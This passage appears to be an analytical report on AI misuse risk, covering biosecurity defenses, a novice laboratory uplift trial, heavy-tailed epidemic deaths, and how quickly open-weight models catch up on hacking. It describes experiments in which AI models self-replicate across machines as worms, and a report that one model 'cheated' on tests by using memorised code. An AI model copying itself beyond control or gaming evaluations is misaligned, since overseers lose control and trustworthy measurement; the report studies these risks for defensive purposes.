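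The time needed for trials and manufacturing limits what AI can do for defenders. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and decisions in a crisis, but also to enable more sophisticated threats. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). But if designing a vaccine takes two days and everything else takes 300, designing it instantly would save less than 1% of the total time. AI would help much more if it shortened trials or manufacturing, or helped doctors notice an outbreak weeks earlier.

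Attackers and defenders both have slow physical steps, so it isn't obvious that AI speeds up attackers more. But an attacker can spend a year on those steps before anyone knows there is a threat, while a vaccine maker can't start until the pathogen appears.

### Defenses that can be ready beforehand

Defenders could avoid that disadvantage with measures that work against pathogens nobody has seen yet. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, proposes a plan based largely on such measures. Esvelt forecast that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. The plan would delay the development and misuse of pathogens capable of causing pandemics, build systems that reliably detect them, and defend people well enough to prevent nearly all infections. Its defenses rely more on protective equipment and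 cleaner indoor air than on vaccines.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason to doubt that so many capable people would lead to many attacks. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern US history killed five people in 2001. This is good evidence that few biologists want to kill strangers, but weaker evidence about Esvelt's forecast, because he expects skilled people to gain destructive power most of them have never had.

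The five main defenses exist to very different degrees:

| Defense | How it helps | What exists at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes it harder to buy the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen | Many large suppliers check orders, mostly against lists of known threats |
| Early detection | Finds a new pathogen before hospitals fill up | Many cities track known diseases in wastewater, but looking for unknown ones is mostly still research |
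| Protective equipment | Stops people from breathing in a virus, whatever it is | Factories make disposable masks by the billion, but few countries have enough good respirators for all essential workers |
| Air cleaning | Removes or kills airborne germs indoors | Hospitals do this in some rooms, but most homes, schools and offices don't |
| Fast vaccines | Protects people before they meet the pathogen | Companies made billions of COVID-19 doses, but only after the first waves of infection |

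Screening is the cheapest of these and can stop an attack before it starts, but its weakness is its reliance on lists. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that fixed lists won't be enough once novel organisms are relatively easy to design. At the time of writing, it judged AI systems still considerably short of that, but it called the efforts to extend screening nascent and warned that they could quickly fall behind. Esvelt's own groups are working on cryptographic methods for making screening secure and universal, according to *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a later paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

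Detection matters most when a disease spreads before symptoms appear. A RAND study of civilian defense describes a "silent" scenario in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone shows visible symptoms. Doctors can't report patients who don't look ill, so air or sewage testing has to be in place already. SecureBio researches both methods. The study also describes a "saturating" scenario, in which the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment. Avoiding sick people would then not be enough, and a society without clean air or good respirators would have few other defenses.

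Air filters and respirators work even if nobody has recognized the pathogen, and a cleverer design would do little to help a virus get through them. So AI changes the value of these defenses less than it changes the value of screening or vaccines. The main obstacles to deploying them are money and time. Refitting a country's buildings takes years, and a government would have to start before any attack had happened to justify the work.

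### RAND's layered strategy

RAND published a strategy in August 2026 for preventing a large-scale biological attack that uses AI. It has nine measures. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who led the work, described them in an interview with RAND as four kinds of defense:

- managing access to information, for example with stronger safeguards on models
- keeping the necessary materials, such as DNA, from bad actors
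- detecting misuse early through real-time monitoring
- responding quickly to an attack and tracing who did it, so that others don't try

Guerra, like Kapoor and Narayanan, points out that getting information is only one of an attacker's many steps, and wants defenders to make each one harder. If four layers of defense each independently stopped half of all plots, only about 6% would get through.

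That figure is probably too optimistic, because few attackers would face all four layers at full strength. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state with a weapons program, though fear of detection and attribution might. Conversely, safeguards might stop the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but the risk of being traced wouldn't deter them. If two layers work only against lone actors and the other two only against states, a quarter of plots get through in this example, about four times as many as when all four layers work.

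Preparedness may also discourage both groups through "deterrence by resilience", a Belfer Center proposal to make adversaries doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or gain them anything. A state would care about all three. A lone attacker who wants as many deaths as possible would presumably also prefer a weapon that works, though some would choose a different weapon.

RAND's strategy also includes limits on some biological data and tools. Guerra told Axios that open-source tools and data, many of them from universities, worry her more than those of drug companies, which already keep theirs private. She would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the most dangerous datasets. The objection is that restrictions slow research, including vaccine research. How much they would slow it depends on how many datasets are restricted and how long scientists at small universities wait for approval.

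Guerra also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still time to build the slower defenses. The evidence on how close the thresholds are comes mainly from studies that measure what people can do when given AI systems.

### The laboratory trial with novices

Brent and McKelvey think biosecurity specialists rely too much on the idea that novices can't acquire tacit laboratory skill from words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this idea than any earlier public study. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together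 modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. The participants' only training was in safety rules and, before the random assignment, four hours on how to use language models. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

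Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI also made no statistically significant difference to any single task, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

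After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a one-quarter reduction in that chance to more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helps at least somewhat was about 85%.

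Small gains could compound over many steps. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by about 2.7. But the researchers' estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval reaching up to 2.35, so the trial shows no sign of this compounding. One likely reason is that the tasks aren't independent, because a careful person who passes one tends to pass the others.

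The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The panel was clearly wrong about how many people with AI would succeed, but AI might still have doubled the chance of success. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

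The trial's low success rates are reassuring, but nine people with almost no experience still got through the core sequence in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without AI. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The need for tacit skill stopped most of these novices, but Brent and McKelvey seem right that it's a weaker barrier than many have assumed.

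A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The participants had a laboratory and a stock of materials, and could fail as often as they liked without raising suspicion. They also did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and never had to combine them into one project. The funders included the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the trial's advisory board, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

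### Why written tests show much larger effects

Computer-based studies find much more uplift. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions, some with images. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly by their scores on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses this test and several others to compare novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one long-form virology test, AI made no clear difference.

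Results on planning are similar. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used AI. When the institute tested models on diagnosing problems with experiments, the best scored almost 90% higher than specialists with doctorates, who got 44%. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, cites trials of this kind in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) as evidence that AI helps people with modest scientific training produce much stronger work.

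A good plan should matter in the laboratory too. If nobody could succeed without one, an AI that tripled the number of people with a workable plan would roughly triple the number of successes, however hard the later steps were. Hong and colleagues found no effect that large. This may be because people with eight weeks and unlimited attempts can find a workable plan online, while people taking a test have to produce one in a few hours. The trial offers some support for this explanation, since the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were correct no more often.

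Another explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the task that required choosing and assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how a skilled person does the work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

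The two laboratory sources differ on whether people who use AI models more are more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. In its own unpublished laboratory studies, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or persistent people may both ask more questions and do better experiments. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the amount of use could distinguish between these explanations.

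### Skilled users, stronger models and agents

The trial shows that mid-2025 models didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't measure how much the same models would help someone with a biology degree, who might gain more because they can spot bad suggestions and ask better questions, or less because they already know much of what the model would tell them.

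The same multiplier adds more risk when it applies to a skilled person. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's chance of completing a difficult project by 1.4. A novice with a 0.1% chance goes up to 0.14%, and a trained biologist with a 10% chance goes up to 14%. The biologist's gain is a hundred times larger, so a hundred novices would have to try for every trained biologist who does before AI added as much risk through novices.

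The participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or what a model could do with extra tools. The estimate of at most a 2.6-fold gain therefore applies to the chatbots available that summer.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions themselves, could remove one of the difficulties that novices had in the trial. Participants had to ask the right question and then recognize a wrong answer, whereas an agent could run specialist software, check the result and correct it before the user saw anything. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents on choosing and operating software that predicts or designs biological molecules. The agents could handle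 the initial steps, which might let people with less expertise use such software. Lee and colleagues recommend testing whether agents can also produce a working design.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that agents will increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project, including automated laboratory equipment. If that equipment worked reliably, tacit skill would matter much less. For now, automated laboratories are expensive and belong to organizations that could check their customers. Someone using an agent on an ordinary laptop would still have to do the pipetting by hand. In the first days of Hong and colleagues' trial, so many participants failed the introductory pipetting test that the researchers had to relax the standard for moving on.

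A new trial with current models would be informative only if it were larger than the one by Hong and colleagues. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in that trial, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate. That is about four times as many per group as that trial had, and each of its participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

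## Harms that copy themselves and harms that stay bounded

Laboratory trials and counts of software flaws help estimate how often attacks will succeed. Expected deaths also depend on how many people each successful attack kills, and that number varies far more. A gunman might kill dozens, while a new contagious disease could kill millions.

A bounded harm grows only as the attacker spends more effort or reaches more targets, while a self-replicating harm spreads from victim to victim with no further effort from the attacker.

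### How infection outgrows effort

Epidemiologists measure spread by R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If an outbreak starts with 10 cases, the total after n rounds of infection is

10 × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ)

| Rounds of infection | R = 0.8 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 208 | 630 |
| 10 | 46 | 1,710 | 20,470 |
| 20 | 50 | about 100,000 | about 21 million |

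If each round takes five days, 20 rounds take 100 days. If the disease kills 1% of the people it infects and R = 2, infections in the first 100 days would kill about 210,000 people. A bomber who killed 20 people with each bomb would need more than 10,000 bombs to kill as many.

Defenses also work differently against the two kinds of harm. Stopping a quarter of the bombs saves about a quarter of the victims, but cutting R by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, prevents more than 99% of the cases in the first 100 days. Many of those cases are only delayed, though. In the simplest epidemic model, where people mix at random and nobody changes their behavior, a disease with R = 2 eventually infects about 80% of the population, and one with R = 1.5 about 58%. If defenders get R below 1, the outbreak dies out.

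Chemical weapons can kill many people, but they don't multiply and spread as a contagious pathogen does. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the gas harmed only people who came into contact with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats self-replication as the difference between biological agents and other weapons of mass destruction, because a small release can become a worldwide disaster. This is too broad, since the harm from some biological weapons is bounded too. Anthrax, for example, hardly ever passes from person to person. An estimate that gives every biological attack the death toll of a pandemic will therefore be too high.

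### Computer worms

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, so it spreads like an epidemic. WannaCry reached 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a week, according to *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017). NotPetya followed weeks later, spreading from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to some of the world's largest companies. The White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, according to *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (Axios, 2018).

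Estimates of the damage are rough. For WannaCry, Johnson reports a security company's early estimate of more than $1 billion for the first four days and later estimates of about $4 billion in total. The usual figure for NotPetya is the US government's estimate of $10 billion, but companies' own reports support only part of that. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a total of $1.2 billion "and climbing" in its review of 2017. A later list on the magazine site Zinio shows six companies losing about $2.3 billion together, including $870 million for the drug company Merck and $400 million for FedEx.

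Neither worm is known to have killed many people. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) studied WannaCry's effect on England's public hospitals in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. The 34 infected hospital organizations admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week and cancelled about 13,500 appointments. Deaths in emergency departments didn't rise. Ghafur and colleagues call this a crude measure of harm, and the count would leave out someone who died months later because a cancelled appointment delayed a cancer diagnosis.

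WannaCry also stopped early because a researcher activated a "kill switch" in the malware on the evening of the attack. A conventional worm can attack only machines with the flaws its makers chose, so different software and newly installed fixes limit its spread. Owners can also unplug a computer, wipe it and restore their files from a backup, whereas death can't be reversed.

### Worms that carry an AI model

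AI could let worms spread without relying on a fixed set of flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that putting a model inside malware wasn't feasible because models were too large. Within months, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) described a worm that runs an open-weight model on the computers it takes over. The model works out a separate attack for each new target, so fixing one flaw doesn't stop the worm. The attacker pays nothing for additional infections, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

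Guan and colleagues tested the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to 61.8% of them on average, in chains of up to seven generations. It also used public descriptions to exploit three flaws published after the model's training had ended. But the researchers had given the machines common weaknesses, and real networks contain many machines without an easy way in.

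The worm also spread slowly, going from one machine to about 21 in a week, which means it doubled roughly every day and a half. At that rate it would need about four weeks to reach 200,000 machines, which WannaCry did in days. This extrapolation from 33 machines is very rough, but even four weeks would be too short for many organizations to install their fixes.

For an AI worm, R is the number of targets each copy attacks multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. In tests by Palisade Research, one small open-weight model copied itself successfully in up to 33% of attempts, and a larger one in 6% to 19%, according to Palisade's summary. At a 33% success rate, the worm dies out unless each copy attacks more than three targets before someone shuts it down. At 6%, each copy has to attack at least 17. The full paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), also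 describes a chain of copies across four machines on three continents.

Cheap household devices are harder for a self-copying model to use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes experiments, published by Anthropic in October 2026, on whether AI models could spread across such devices. A very large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. It was far too big to run on them, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without its help. Anthropic estimated that a small model on a $55 television box would need at least 28 hours to set up the next copy. It projected that models of about 30 billion parameters might become capable enough by the end of 2026, but being capable enough wouldn't make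 them fast.

Outside experts thought the danger was real but less new than it sounds. Michael Bailey, who studies networks of hijacked devices at Georgia Tech, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the break-in method used in the test was trivial. He expects AI to take over the work people already do to adapt malware to new devices, which would make attacks cheaper but not fundamentally different. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that such a worm would be hard to eliminate because it would have no central point of control.

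AI could therefore make worms spread further and last longer. They would still kill people only through the machines they disabled.

### Why rare events dominate the average

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023, during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. An earlier study, described by Medical Xpress (2022), put excess deaths at 18.2 million in the first two years. The deadliest known terrorist attack, on September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people, so it would take more than 7,000 attacks of that size to match the WHO estimate. Nobody has shown that COVID-19 came from an attack, but the pandemic shows how many people a contagious disease can kill even with modern medicine.

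A harm is heavy-tailed if very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the average. One example is a power law, in which the chance of more than x deaths is

P(X > x) = C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α sets how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2, an event ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, so the largest events add little to the average. If α is 0.5, an event ten times as large is only about three times as rare, so the largest events account for most of it.

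Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied epidemics over the past 2,500 years and concluded that their death tolls are extremely heavy-tailed. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts α clearly below 1, which would make the average infinite under the formula. Cirillo and Taleb get a large but finite risk after accounting for the fact that an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. They object to comparing deaths from infectious disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which never multiply.

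Growth by infection helps explain the heavy tail because modest differences in the growth rate produce very different numbers of cases. If cases grow 5% a day for 100 days, one case becomes about 130. At 10% a day it becomes about 14,000, and at 15% about 1.2 million.

If an outbreak grows at a steady rate r for t days, one case becomes e^(rt) cases. Suppose r varies between outbreaks according to an exponential distribution with average m, which makes very high rates extremely unlikely. The chance of more than x cases is then x^(−1/(mt)), a power law with α = 1/(mt). The longer outbreaks grow before anyone controls them, the smaller α becomes and the more the largest outbreaks dominate the total number of cases.

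The statistics are less certain than the mechanism. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same data and found that other distributions fit as well as a power law. One is the log-normal, which Corral uses in a *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). The log-normal has a finite average but is still heavy-tailed in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is about how extreme the tail is. The data cover 72 natural epidemics, many with unreliable ancient death counts, and nobody knows whether deliberate epidemics would follow the same pattern.

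When rare, extreme events account for much of the expected harm, a long period without one is weak evidence about the average harm. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be about 95%. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing none would be about 61%.

Financial losses from cyberattacks may also have a heavy tail. Tom Johansmeyer, the former head of a firm that estimates insurance losses, counted 21 cyberattacks since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars and affected many companies. They cost about $310 billion in total, and two worms from 2003 and 2004, SoBig and MyDoom, caused 42% of that. Johansmeyer argues that people exaggerate the danger of a cyber catastrophe, partly because 93% of the losses occurred by 2008. Many of the underlying estimates come from news sites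 and company blogs that give no method, so these percentages are only suggestive.

### Whether biology dominates expected deaths

These facts support a common argument that biological attacks account for most of the expected deaths from AI misuse, even if cyberattacks are far more frequent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) single out biological weapons because they can spread on their own.

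Suppose there are 10,000 serious cyberattacks a year and each causes 0.05 deaths on average, mostly by disrupting hospitals, for a total of 500 deaths a year. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million people. That makes 20,000 expected deaths a year, 40 times as many. The expected deaths would be equal if the yearly chance of the pandemic were 1 in 40,000. We can't tell from records of past attacks whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 40,000, so the comparison depends on judgments about how hard the attack is and how many people would try.

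One reply is that cyberattacks could kill many more people if essential services failed together. England's hospitals coped with WannaCry partly because patients could go elsewhere, and Ghafur and colleagues say they don't know what would happen in a larger attack. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have an independent 1% chance of shutting down on a given day. On average one shuts, and other hospitals can take its patients. If all 100 instead depend on the same software, which has a 1% chance of failing that day, the average is still one, but if the software fails, all 100 shut and none can take patients from the others. Deaths could then rise much faster than the number of hospitals affected.

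Many online services can depend on the same company. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network, and also disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. According to Engadget, Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many users. A long power failure would be much worse because water pumps and hospitals need electricity.

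But these deaths are bounded by how many people depend on the service and how long repairs take. To kill millions, an attack would probably have to cut off power or water to a very large population for weeks, despite emergency supplies and manual controls.

Cyberattacks could also lead to war, which could easily kill more people than the attacks themselves. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure contribute to instability and may raise the risk of conflict between great powers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people don't usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic, but cites an argument that cyberwarfare is an underappreciated threat. The risk of war depends mostly on what governments do, so it is a weaker reason to worry about AI giving amateurs new skills.

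Another reply is that many outbreaks fade out by chance. If nine in ten infected people infect nobody and the tenth infects 20, R is 2, but an outbreak that starts with one case still dies out about 92% of the time. One that starts with ten cases dies out about 43% of the time. R alone therefore overstates the danger of a small release, although chance extinction is much less likely once many people are infected.

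Countermeasures such as respirators and cleaner air lower the risk further by reducing R. If half of all engineered outbreaks faded out and defenses cut deaths in the rest by 80%, the 20,000 expected deaths in the example would fall to 2,000, still four times the figure for cyberattacks. If the yearly chance of an attack were also 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, expected deaths from engineered pandemics would fall to 200, fewer than from cyberattacks.

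## How fast dangerous capabilities reach more people

Dangerous capabilities can spread suddenly, when a developer publishes a model's weights, or gradually, as prices fall. For hacking skills, researchers have begun to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. In 2026, the lag was typically four to seven months.

### Routes of spread

Dangerous capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, eleven days later. But people who download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about three trillion parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of more than a hundred high-end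 gaming graphics cards, so most people would have to rent computers from a company that might notice what they were doing.

Falling computing costs make it easier for more people to get dangerous capabilities. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. This can happen even if nobody leaks or publishes the original model, because other developers learn to get the same performance from smaller ones.

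Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights, through a method called distillation. They send the closed model many questions and train their own model to answer similarly. If the closed model refuses most hacking requests, its answers contain few examples of hacking to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on writing exploits. This is the news site's guess, and the government institutes that tested the model didn't offer that explanation.

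People can also steal a model's weights or get into a restricted model without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating how a group of users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. Someone who steals the weights can keep using the model indefinitely, but a developer that discovers unauthorized access can cut it off. The incident therefore probably spread the capability much less than a theft of the weights would have, but it shows that a company can lose control of who uses a model even after restricting it to a few trusted partners.

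### What AISI measured

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the capability lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

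The researchers used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The researchers also ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

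| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable closed model on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| Lag on the 70 tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Progress through the simulated network | About as far as Opus 4.5, under 7 months older | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 |
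| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months, because it did worse there than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't the best even when it was released.

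AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. When a model gets stuck, the researchers also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The network has no active defenders or security software. But AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

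The study covered only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying the result to other capabilities. The study also doesn't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. A four-month lag in June means that open-weight models had matched the closed models of February, but they may not match those of June by October.

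### Why Epoch AI found a different trend

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measures the lag in general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. Epoch AI therefore found a slightly growing lag, while AISI found a shrinking one.

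The two comparisons differ partly because they start at different times. Epoch's earlier figure is an average over almost three years, while the earlier figure from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers nine months of 2025. Their figures for 2026 are close, and they differ mostly about the earlier period. Open-weight models may have been further behind in hacking than in general ability in 2025 and then caught up. But the general lag in 2025 is uncertain, since AISI had estimated it at four to eight months using outside data.

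Epoch and AISI also measure the lag differently. Epoch averages the lag over every day, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. AISI measures it on the day an open-weight model is released, when it is shortest. If GLM-5.2 was four months behind at release and no better open-weight model appeared for two months, the lag would grow to six months and average five over that period.

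Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up makes the estimated lag shorter. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as level. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag in 2026 would be six months.

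Epoch gives two further reasons why its figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on improving public scores. And companies sometimes don't release their most capable models, so the best closed model in Epoch's data may not be the best one that exists.

### Later open-weight models

Kimi K3 was the next test of whether open-weight models would keep up. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

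That single success came only about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the network. But K3 was far less reliable than the leading closed models, which completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. It was also far behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. The leading US models gained full control over the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did.

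GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026, was much stronger. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This suggests a lag of about four months. Anthropic sells a competing product and has a reason to emphasize the danger of open weights, so independent results matter. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* calculates a lag of 6 to 7 months for the same model, using an Epoch index that covers only hacking.

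Tests by the security company Irregular point to a similar or longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular also found that in about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs it reviewed, the model had used code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, and it means that some scores on public code overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen.

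Meanwhile the best closed models have moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended simulated network with no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network again had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar skill would arrive between January and April 2027, before many organizations could replace old equipment.

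### How fast the price falls

The price of a fixed capability can fall quickly even when the best models get more expensive. In AISI's data, tasks that cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 four months later, a fall of about 60%. At that rate, the price would drop about fifteenfold in a year. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the price of its comparison tasks fell about 45-fold in five months.

These two figures are too far apart to support a single yearly rate. They depend on which company offers a cheap model and how much profit it takes. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the actual computing costs may have differed. The comparison also covers only tasks that both models solved every time. Prices may fall more slowly for harder tasks, where a cheap model needs several attempts or never succeeds.

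The cost that matters to an attacker is the cost per success. A $1.19 run that works one time in a hundred costs about as much per success as an $85 run that works seven times in ten. But a hundred attempts give a defender many more chances to notice.

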